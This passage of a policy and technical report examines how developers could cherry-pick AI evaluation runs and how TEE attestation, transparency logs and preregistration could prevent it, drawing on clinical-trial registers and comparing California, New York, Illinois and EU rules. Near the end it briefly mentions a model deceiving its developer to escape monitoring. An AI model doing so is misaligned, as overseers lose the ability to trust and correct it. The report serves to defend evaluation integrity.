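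### Keeping the result sealed

The simplest way to seal a result is for the TEE to keep the key and release it after receiving the receipt for the closing entry. But if the power fails before the TEE releases the key, the key is lost and nobody can read the result. A company can't use such failures to discard only its bad results, because it hasn't seen the score, but an honest company could lose a good result.

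The randomness beacon drand could get around this because it supports *timelock encryption*, which encrypts a message so that only the value from a chosen future round can open it. The TEE could encrypt the result to a round just after the deadline for closing entries. Anyone could then open it after that round, even if the TEE no longer existed. If the company blocked the closing entry until it could read the result, the log would no longer accept the entry.

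The company might still guess the result from how long the run takes or how large the sealed file is. The TEE can hide both by sending the closing entry at a fixed time and padding every sealed result to the same length. Waiting would slow down short runs, and the machine's owner could still measure the processor's power use. The activity of an agent that browses the internet during its test would be even harder to hide. A company that has rehearsed the test elsewhere may not need any of these clues, because it knows roughly what to expect.

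Readers also depend on the log's operator, who could help a company by hiding an opening entry or harm a competitor by refusing a closing one. Using several logs helps with both problems. The TEE should require receipts for the opening entry from all the logs named in the plan, so that a run stays visible as long as one log's operator is honest. For the closing entry, receipts from most of the logs should be enough, so that one broken log or hostile operator can't make a good run count as a failure.

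### Why a TEE can't keep the count by itself

A TEE could instead count its own runs and put the number in each attestation. Readers who saw "run 5" would know there had been four earlier runs. But the TEE's memory is wiped when it shuts down, so it has to save the count somewhere else, usually in an encrypted and signed file on the machine's disk.

The owner of the machine can't change the number in this file but can copy the file. Suppose the file contains a 4. The owner copies it, lets the TEE carry out run 5, doesn't like the score and puts the old copy back. When the TEE restarts, it reads the 4 from a properly signed file and labels the next run "run 5" as well. The owner can do this twenty times and publish the best "run 5". This is a *rollback attack*, and it works even though the hardware and the encryption are sound.

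The enclaves of Schnabl and colleagues save nothing, so they have no old files. This protects users, because no trace of one person's prompts can reach the next session, but it also means the enclaves cannot keep a count of runs across sessions.

Some hardware has a counter that can only go up, so the TEE can detect an old copy of the file by comparing it with the counter. However, each counter belongs to one machine, so a developer with a hundred machines could produce a "run 1" on each.

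The count therefore has to be kept outside the developer's machines, and the log can keep it. The log accepts an opening entry only if it has the next unused run number under that plan. If the owner restores an old file and the TEE tries to open run 5 again, the log rejects the entry because run 5 already exists. The owner might then give the TEE the old receipt for run 5, but each opening entry contains a fresh random value, so the TEE rejects a receipt with the old one.

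A more powerful attacker might copy the entire memory of a running TEE just before the receipt arrives and restore it later, so that the old receipt would still match the random value in memory. Modern TEEs are designed to prevent this, although Schnabl and colleagues list memory snapshots and virtual-machine rollbacks among the attacks their design must consider. The other rules would limit the damage. If the TEE derives its seeds from the receipt, the repeated run will be much the same as the first. The log will accept only one closing entry for the two, so the attacker will have to choose between two sealed results without reading either.

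### When is it a new model?

A log makes it easy to look up every run of a model by its hash, but changing a single weight gives the model a new hash with no entries under it. A company could keep making and testing such copies until one passed, and anyone who looked up that copy's hash would see only one opening, one closing and a pass.

Readers need to see all the entries for closely related models together. SCITT's issuer and subject fields could group these entries, with the company as the issuer and the release, such as "autumn assistant", as the subject. But the issuer defines the subject, so a company could invent a new subject after each failure, or create a new issuer. NoCherry's name rule has the same problem, and works only if somebody controls who can register a name.

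Certificate Transparency handles part of this problem by requiring every submission to include a chain of certificates leading back to an authority the log accepts. This lets readers attribute each entry to an issuer and protects the log from junk. An evaluation log could similarly accept only keys that a regulator or company registry had tied to a legally accountable company, with subsidiaries listed under their parent.

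The log's rules could also require companies to name each model's parent, the model it was trained or converted from, and have the new model inherit the parent's record. A TEE can confirm some of these relationships. In Schnabl and colleagues' preparation protocol, it attests that a rounded model came from a particular full-size one, and it could do the same for a model produced by a short period of further training. But this proves only the relationships that a company declares, so a company that wanted a clean record could claim that an altered copy of an existing model was entirely new.

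Comparing the weights would catch the simplest version of this trick, because two models that differ in one weight out of billions are obviously related. A company could get around a simple comparison by reordering the model's neurons, which moves almost all the weights to new positions without changing what the model does. A better comparison would allow for reordering, but the company could then train the model a little more. Enough extra training does produce a different model, and no hash or formula can determine exactly how much is enough.

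Counting by company is therefore safer than counting by model. If a company opened 30 runs of the same test on 25 different hashes in a month and published one pass, readers have good reason to ask about the other 29. There may be an innocent explanation, since developers often test many checkpoints during training. In that case the company should be able to explain its entries, and the plan can state beforehand which checkpoint will be released.

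### Runs that leave no entry

Even a perfect log contains only the runs submitted to it. A developer with a copy of the test can do practice runs on an ordinary machine, where no TEE will send an opening entry. The log's count for a given test is complete only if the test can't be decrypted outside a TEE that waits for a receipt.

The meaning of a count of three runs therefore depends on the test. If the test is secret and the auditor encrypts it for each TEE, the model was tested three times, as long as nobody, including the auditor, leaked the questions. With a public benchmark such as MMLU, the company may have made hundreds of unofficial runs besides the three official ones. Logging still helps with a public benchmark, because the company can't make ten official runs and hide nine, but readers shouldn't use the count as the N in the best-of-N correction.

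The auditor can strengthen the link between the test and the log by keeping the decryption key until it has itself checked the receipt for the opening entry. The TEE then can't begin without an entry, even if its program contains a mistake. The auditor would have to be available for every run, though, so a company might have to wait if the auditor's server was down.

### What the log gives away

Certificates are public documents, and Laurie and colleagues say that log operators shouldn't restrict access to the entries. Companies would be far less comfortable with a public record of their evaluations. A competitor that saw 40 runs of a hacking test on an unknown model in May could guess that a release was coming and what the model would be good at. Attackers might also use a list of failed safety tests to find a model's weaknesses before the company had fixed them.

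The log could store a salted hash of each entry instead of its details. Birkholz and colleagues allow a log to keep only hashes to protect confidentiality, but point out that the remaining data can reveal the order in which products were built and signed. A burst of hashed entries would show that a company was running many evaluations, but not which ones.

Suppose the log shows only each company's name and its totals, such as 47 openings and 46 closings. When a company publishes a result, it reveals the plan and log entries for that result. Because the totals are public, the company can't deny that other entries exist, but it can claim they were for different tests. Readers couldn't tell if 20 of them were failed attempts at the same test.

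The company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that exactly three of its 47 hidden entries were for this test, without revealing anything else about the other 44. The proof would involve only 47 short records, so it would take far less computation than proving a model's answers. The auditor would have to supply the test name in each record. If the name came from a hash of the test file, the company and a friendly auditor could change a comma in the file and start a new count. The proof would be less useful for counting runs on related models, because a computer can check whether two names match but not whether two models are the same product.

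A regulator or an independent auditor could also read all the entries in confidence and confirm the number of related runs. They can deal with questions such as whether two models are the same product, but outsiders have to trust their answers. The log's rules could also require companies to reveal every entry after a fixed period, perhaps two years. By then the commercial secrets would matter less and anyone could check those answers, but customers would have been relying on the published result until then.

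## How well has preregistration worked where it has been tried?

Medical researchers have been able to file their study plans in a large public register since 2000, and other researchers have spent years checking whether the studies followed those plans. Registration has made selective reporting much easier to catch but has done less to prevent it.

The main US register is ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers enter a trial's design and its *primary outcome*, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration before a trial starts as a condition of publication. A 2007 US law also requires many trials to be registered and their results posted.

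### Antidepressants

Finding out which trials are missing from the journals requires a separate list of the trials that took place. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has one because companies seeking approval for a drug must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, whatever the results. In 2008, Erick Turner's group used the FDA's files to check what companies had published about 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, did the same for four newer drugs.

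They called a trial negative if the FDA had not found that the drug clearly beat a placebo, and checked whether a journal article reported the same conclusion. They also compared the drugs' *effect size*, the difference between the drug and placebo groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Turner and colleagues' comparison | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
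| Positive trials published as positive | nearly all | 15 of 15 |
| Negative trials published as negative | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Journal articles made the older drugs look about a third more effective than they were, and the newer ones about a fifth. The figure for the newer drugs is shaky, because the gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

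Six of the newer drugs' negative trials never appeared in a journal. Two others appeared in a single paper, which combined their data and handled dropouts by a different method from the one planned. The combined result was statistically significant. Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials by the planned method and got an effect size of only 0.10, which could easily have been chance.

Their list of trials also provides weak evidence about registration. It gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 newer trials. All 22 appeared in a journal in some form, compared with two of the eight without a number. Among the negative trials, journals accurately reported six of the eight with a number and one of the seven without. However, five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about one product could explain most of the difference.

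Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in why trials of the newer drugs were reported better than trials of the older ones. But companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant trials, and might have become more open even without a register. The newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished.

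### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers publish nearly all the institute's large trials, so unpublished trials were unlikely to distort the results much.

Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

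Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period measured many things and then presented the best result as the main one. The later trials offer some support for this, because 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, about half the later trials might have claimed success, which is close to the 57% before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials had compared drugs with more effective alternatives, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods.

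Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides registration. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute took a larger part in designing the trials. Because none of the earlier trials were registered and all of the later ones were, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call registration the cause.

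Registration also can't be what made researchers choose a primary outcome at the start of 18 of the 25 later trials, because those trials had received their first funding before the register opened in 2000. "Registered" here means registered before publication, so registration might still have discouraged those researchers from switching outcomes at the last minute.

A randomised experiment could settle the matter by requiring only some trials to register. Such an experiment would be hard to run now, because the Declaration of Helsinki, the main ethical code for medical research, requires every study involving people to be registered before it recruits anyone.

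### Do the papers match the plans?

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015 against the plan from before the trial began. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, about five per trial.

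Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the paper disclosed it. They did not try to judge whether each change made the treatment look better.

Each additional outcome is another chance of a lucky result. The trials had planned an average of 12 secondary outcomes. If a useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one of them, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it seems to help on at least one is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, so the true chance would be lower, but a researcher who can promote any of the 12 to the main result is still clearly more likely to find an apparent benefit than one who can't.

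The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs, and *The Lancet* published most of its letters but took an average of 150 days. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes, but some editors didn't seem to accept it. *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for example, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results.

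*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 70 other checks of published studies against their registrations. It covers 6,314 studies and estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have a primary outcome that differs from the registered one. The checks varied so much that a new one might find anything from 10% to 68%. Later checks did not find clearly lower rates than earlier ones. Many checks did not report whether researchers had disclosed the changes, so some discrepancies may be harmless.

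It is less clear how often people switch outcomes to get a better result. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found a switched primary outcome in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 papers mentioned the switch. The effect of the switch could be judged in 16 cases, and in 6 it favoured a significant result. Some of the other switches may have been careless. But *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study that found a more suspicious pattern in stroke trials, in which negative findings were associated with omitting outcomes and positive findings with adding them.

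Even the results that researchers post on the register often differ from those in their papers. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one such difference in 74% of the late-stage trials they checked in prominent journals. A signed attestation would make such mismatches easy to spot in an AI evaluation.

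### A legal duty that nobody enforced

US law requires the researchers responsible for a clinical trial to post its results within 12 months of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, describe compliance as poor and not improving. They checked the whole ClinicalTrials.gov register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due under the detailed rules that took effect in 2017. Researchers had posted results for 63.8% of these trials, and had done so on time for 40.9%.

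The FDA could fine a trial's sponsor more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that it had taken any action. By the time Turner and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper, the uncollected fines had reached more than $5 billion. Drug companies were more likely than universities to report on time. The US government's own trials were reported on time least often, at 31.4%.

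These percentages cover only trials that fall under the law. ClinicalTrials.gov had records of more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the reporting duty does not apply to most of them.

Even an unenforced law may have some effect. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers about 1,600 trials whose results were due by international good-practice standards. The law required almost none of them to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and about 90% had no results there in October 2020, compared with 36% of the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the UK researchers may have published their results elsewhere.

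Compliance was far better where a company needed something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looks at trials behind newly approved drugs for psychiatric and neurological conditions. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the 2007 law and for all 41 that came under it. Of the 29 trials without a positive result before the law, 10 were missing from the journals and 7 had misleading write-ups. Of the six such trials after it, one had a misleading write-up. Six trials are too few to support a firm conclusion, and, as in any before-and-after comparison, something other than the law may have caused the change. The study also leaves out drugs that never won approval, whose makers had less reason to please the FDA.

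### Registered reports in psychology

Registration doesn't remove a journal's preference for exciting results. In a *registered report*, the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data. More than 300 journals offered this format by late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, but few major medical journals did.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The evidence supported the researchers' first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

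That difference is very large, but nobody assigned the studies to the two formats at random. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments, often because somebody doubted them, and researchers may also choose the format for ideas that are less likely to work. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the comparison can't show what the plan would achieve alone. An AI developer that preregisters a test but can still withhold the result has only the fixed plan.

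### Machine learning

In 2020 and 2021, reviewers for workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judged proposals for experiments before anyone had run them. Teams with accepted proposals could then run the experiments and report what they found. The workshops showed that some researchers were willing to work this way, but there was no matched group of ordinary papers, so there was no way to measure whether the results were more reliable. The format has not become a standard way to publish at the field's main conferences.

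*Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, the source of the two-part protocol, also included a small study in which machine-learning researchers tried a preregistration template. Interviews and trial use can show whether people understand the template, but not whether filling it in makes published scores less inflated.

The most detailed recent advice is in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026. It covers experiments on people, such as giving half of a group of volunteers access to an AI model and comparing how well the two halves do a task. One of its 33 guidelines is that researchers should register their plan before they start, keep every version public, record deviations as they happen and say in the final report how closely they followed the plan. Another is that new claims about what AI causes should rest on a result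 that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the usual 5%.

The guidelines also distinguish between disclosing a practice and having someone check it. At the lowest level, researchers say that they preregistered. At the third of four levels, an independent party confirms that the plan was complete and had a date stamp from before data collection. This check addresses a weakness that medical registers have had from the beginning. Nobody has tested whether researchers who follow the guidelines produce better work, and the guidelines exclude benchmark tests, which provide most of the scores that AI developers publish.

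No published study appears to have measured how preregistration affects AI evaluation results. Such a study would have little data at present, since the preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the *Evaluation Cards* collection.

AI would still be a better field than medicine for the missing experiment on whether preregistration works, because repeating 55 benchmark runs might take only a few days, whereas nobody can repeat 55 heart trials to see which results were real. Developers could agree to preregister their tests on a randomly chosen half of a set of benchmarks and report the other half in their usual way. Outsiders would then rerun all the tests with new seeds. If preregistration works, published scores should exceed rerun scores by less on the preregistered benchmarks than on the others.

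### What made registration work

For preregistration to work, somebody has to compare the report with the plan and be able to act on what they find. The FDA does both, because it receives the plan before a trial starts and decides whether to approve the drug. Peer reviewers are in a weaker position. In one trial covered by *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies*, reviewers received information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues found many discrepancies but couldn't make the journals correct them.

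Their comparisons were also slow, taking one to seven hours per trial, because researchers describe the same outcome in different words. Checking AI evaluations could be faster. If a plan consists of hashes, seeds and a number of runs, a program can check an attestation against it in seconds. People would still have to read the parts a program can't judge, such as the reasons for a rerun.

Penalties also seem to work when they are quick and certain. ClinicalTrials.gov had few registrations in its first years. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, and the following year the registration rate rose by 73% within five months. This is another before-and-after comparison, but the period is so short that few other explanations are plausible. In contrast, sponsors ignored potentially enormous fines for missing results because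 nobody collected the fines. For AI developers, a penalty similar to a journal's refusal might be customers or regulators treating a missing result as a failed test.

However, people may do only enough to avoid the penalty. Researchers registered 49 of the 101 colorectal cancer trials late, which let them include a registry number in the paper but gave readers no assurance that the plan came first.

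A plan also has to be specific enough for readers to tell whether the report departed from it. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 559 published trials. Four were unregistered, 92 were registered only after they had finished, and 74 had a registry entry with no clear primary outcome. Of the other 389 trials, 130 changed at least one primary outcome. Only 259 of the 559 trials (46%) registered clear primary outcomes before they ended and kept to them in the published report.

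### How AI evaluations differ from trials

A drug trial is hard to hide because doctors, hospitals and ethics committees all know that it is taking place. It is even harder to repeat, because trials are large and expensive. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, and the heart trials each cost more than $500,000 a year. A company can learn from smaller early trials, but it can't run the final trial thirty times in private before registering it.

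An AI developer can often rehearse an evaluation before preregistering it, because rehearsals leave no patients or hospital records behind. Drug companies rarely have this opportunity, so the studies of medical registers provide little evidence about how well preregistration would work against rehearsal. An evaluation needs a further defence, such as a test that the developer hasn't seen.

Timing rules that suit medicine would also be far too loose for AI evaluations. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US law allows researchers to register up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. In a long trial, they will usually have learned very little by then, and in many trials they don't know which patients are receiving the drug until the end. A developer sees each score as soon as a run finishes, and at eight minutes per run of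 MMLU, one machine could produce almost 3,800 scores in 21 days. A one-year deadline for reporting results would also be too long, since the developer might have replaced the model by then.

Turner's group could count hidden antidepressant trials because companies had to tell the FDA about all of them. No regulator has a complete list of AI evaluations, and a log of attested runs would provide only part of one. Anyone repeating the study for AI models could count the published scores but would have no complete list to compare them with.

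The direction of the bias can also differ. In medicine, a company usually hopes to find an effect, so Kaplan and Irvin could treat the rise in null results as a possible sign of greater honesty. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities wants a null result. If developers began to preregister these tests and nearly all the tests then found nothing, the models might be safe, or the developers might have planned weak tests.

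## What do reporting standards, laws and developers now require?

None of the main reporting standards or laws for the most powerful AI models explicitly requires developers to report every evaluation run. Several call for a summary of results, and an Illinois law will require an audit from 2028. How much each one limits selective reporting depends on whether developers must name their tests in advance, whether they must report every run, whether an outsider can check that nothing is missing, and what happens after a breach.

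### Reporting standards

STREAM, the standard McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests, comes closest to addressing selective reporting. Outsiders can use this voluntary checklist to grade a developer's report, giving partial credit for a minimum answer to each item and full credit for a complete one.

For full credit under STREAM, a report must give the number of runs behind its published statistics. A developer that made 50 runs and averaged the ten it preferred could truthfully report "ten". To reveal this selection, STREAM would need to require the total number of runs, including those the developer left out.

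The standard also asks for results under other test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or a statement that the developer tried none. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routine reporting of these results will discourage cherry-picking. In their hypothetical example, a model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets higher limits on time and length and the best of five answers is counted. Without this item, a company that wanted its model to look harmless would have a good reason to publish only the first figure. But the item covers major changes that matter for safety, so a developer probably wouldn't have to mention that it tried thirty wordings of the same prompt.

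Under STREAM, a report must also state which results would have changed its conclusions and, for full credit, whether the developer preregistered these criteria, either publicly or with a credible third party. In another invented example, a company tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand which five findings would worry it, and that any three of them would raise the model's risk level. As the item is worded, a developer that says it didn't preregister seems to earn the same credit as one that did, because STREAM grades how openly a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

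Some details are too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer show these to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for discarded runs, since the body could confirm how many there were without revealing the test questions.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Audit Cards* that evaluation reports should explain who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. These details help readers judge whether the evaluators could have noticed a missing run, although they don't include a count of runs. For example, someone who tested a model for three days through its ordinary online service would not know what the developer's own teams had found.

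*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each score. It is separate from the similarly named *Evaluation Cards*. The template has no field for the number of runs or for withheld results. In the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, the safety fields all contain "N.A.", so a reader can't tell whether the developer ran no safety tests or ran some and didn't report them. If the card had separate entries for "not tested" and "tested but not reported", a developer that withheld results would at least have to either admit it or lie. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for challenging their claims and to name the team that will respond, so that suspicious readers would know where to ask.

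### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Only seven reports gave any information about the evaluators' access, only three gave any about how the evaluators were selected or paid, and none gave a full account of either.

The sample includes Anthropic's system card for Claude 3 and OpenAI's for o1, both dated late 2024. Both cards scored 1 for methods, limitations and most other items, and 0 for how the company chose and paid evaluators. They differed only on access, where OpenAI's card scored 1 and Anthropic's 0. The grading had no separate item for the number of attempts, the prompts tried or the results left out, so even a perfect grade would not have shown that a card was complete. Both companies have released many models since then and may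 now disclose more.

Reporting still appears poor across the field in more recent figures. *Evaluation Cards* collected over 100,000 results from developers, leaderboards and other sources, and 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may come from selective reporting and others from ordinary differences in set-up, but readers can't tell which is which when the settings are missing.

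### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). These large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains their approach, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

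The framework works partly like preregistration, because its thresholds are public before the next model's results come in. But the company writes the framework and can describe its tests in general terms. It can also change the framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The text doesn't appear to prohibit a company from raising a threshold that its model has just crossed, releasing the model, and explaining the change a few weeks later.

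The duty to summarise results applies to assessments, not individual runs. One assessment might involve 200 runs, and the company decides which to mention.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover some selective reporting. Suppose a company runs a weapons test on its model twenty times, gets alarming results in four runs, and publishes one clean run as evidence that the model is harmless. A court might well call that misleading, even though the run was genuine. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Somebody, most likely an employee, would also have to find out about the other nineteen runs. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation.

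Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made confidential any assessments of models used only inside the company. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), large developers will have to publish their assessment results before releasing a new model, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened a registration portal for them on 10 November 2026. A week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law.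 The state also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review companies' frameworks. If the centre gets access to the models, it could rerun published tests and expose inflated scores, but it still wouldn't learn how many runs a company had discarded.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

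The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on what it finds. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions.

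Auditors check compliance with the act, which doesn't require companies to report every run. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had discarded nineteen runs, as long as its summary wasn't misleading. But an auditor who reads the internal records has a good chance of noticing those runs and asking whether the summary was fair. The outcome will depend largely on whether auditors think they reasonably need a full list of runs.

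Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Among other California bills from 2025, SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Dhar and colleagues want evaluation reports to include this evidence. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help a regulator judge the quality of a test, but unless the regulator picks them,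 it has to trust that the company chose them at random.

More rules may follow. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what Congress will do about AI, and that the states may act faster.

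### What developers have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, known as *embedded evaluators*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

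| Instrument | Must the developer name its tests in advance? | Must it report every run? | Can an outsider check for missing runs? | What follows a breach? | Provision relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No, but it must say whether it preregistered how it would interpret results | No, only the number behind the published statistics | Only if a third party sees the records | A lower grade | Items 4(ii), 4(iii) and 6(ii) |
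| Audit Cards | No | No | No, but readers learn what access evaluators had | Nothing | The six features to report |
| EvalCards | No | No | No, but readers can challenge a claim | Nothing | Template and response procedure |
| Evaluation Cards | No, but a card can link to a preregistration | No | No | Nothing | Reporting framework |
| California SB 53 | Thresholds, but not each test | No, only summaries of assessments | Only through a whistleblower | Up to $1 million | Section 22757.12(a), (c) and (e) |
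| New York RAISE Act | A general framework | No, only results of assessments | Partly, if the state reruns tests | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Framework and transparency report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Thresholds, but not each test | No, only summaries of assessments | An auditor might, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Sections 10(a), (c), (d), (f) and 25 |
| EU AI Act | Standardised protocols, but no filed plan | No | The European Commission can request documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Articles 55, 91, 92 and 101 |
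| White House accord | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | Possibly the external auditor | No legal penalty | Reported terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Not in the reported pledges | Not in the reported pledges | Depends on their access | No legal penalty | Public pledges |

### Should the law require developers to report every confirmatory run?

To enforce a ban on misleading statements against a developer that left out runs, a regulator has to find those runs, show that leaving them out misled people, and overcome a claim of good faith. If the law required developers to report every confirmatory run, the regulator would only have to show that a run took place and that the developer didn't report it.

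Such a duty would also protect honest companies. A company that reports all its runs looks worse than a rival that has an equally good model but publishes only its best run. No company has much reason to be the first to report everything, but each would lose less by doing so if its rivals had to do the same.

A duty to report runs doesn't require any extra runs, and the scores already exist in a file, so it is compatible with Dhar and colleagues' warning that reporting requirements shouldn't push developers into evaluations that need too much computing. It would mainly take staff time, to write plans and explain deviations. That could be a burden for a small laboratory, but the state laws already reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and a reporting duty could do the same.

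Companies might also object that a list of runs would reveal trade secrets, such as the abilities of an unreleased model. The California and Illinois laws already let a company redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, provided it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keeps the full version for five years. Under the same rule, a company could hide what a test was about while still disclosing the run. An auditor could read the redacted details, as in Illinois.

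A duty to report could also discourage voluntary testing. If every bad result became public, a company might drop a hacking test that it wasn't required to run. California's law and the Illinois law, much of which is modelled on it, require a company to summarise only the assessments it makes under its own framework, so a company with a short framework has less to report.

Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that a company couldn't avoid a bad result by not testing. If the company wanted to use any other test to support a public claim, it could be required to register a plan first and report every run under that plan. Its exploratory runs would stay private.

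Under this answer, a company could still keep quiet about something alarming it found in an exploratory run. The rules on reporting safety incidents wouldn't necessarily help. In California and Illinois, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Lawmakers presumably wanted to avoid punishing companies for looking for it. A confidential report to the regulator might be a reasonable compromise for the most serious findings.

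Finally, a large developer could publish thousands of scores, making it hard for readers to find the one that matters. A registered plan helps by identifying the main result in advance, and each run needs only one line in a table. Illinois already requires summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims easier to verify, and the collection behind *Evaluation Cards* shows that software can handle a very large number of results. It also shows that the results are of limited use when basic settings are missing, so the law would have to list the required fields.

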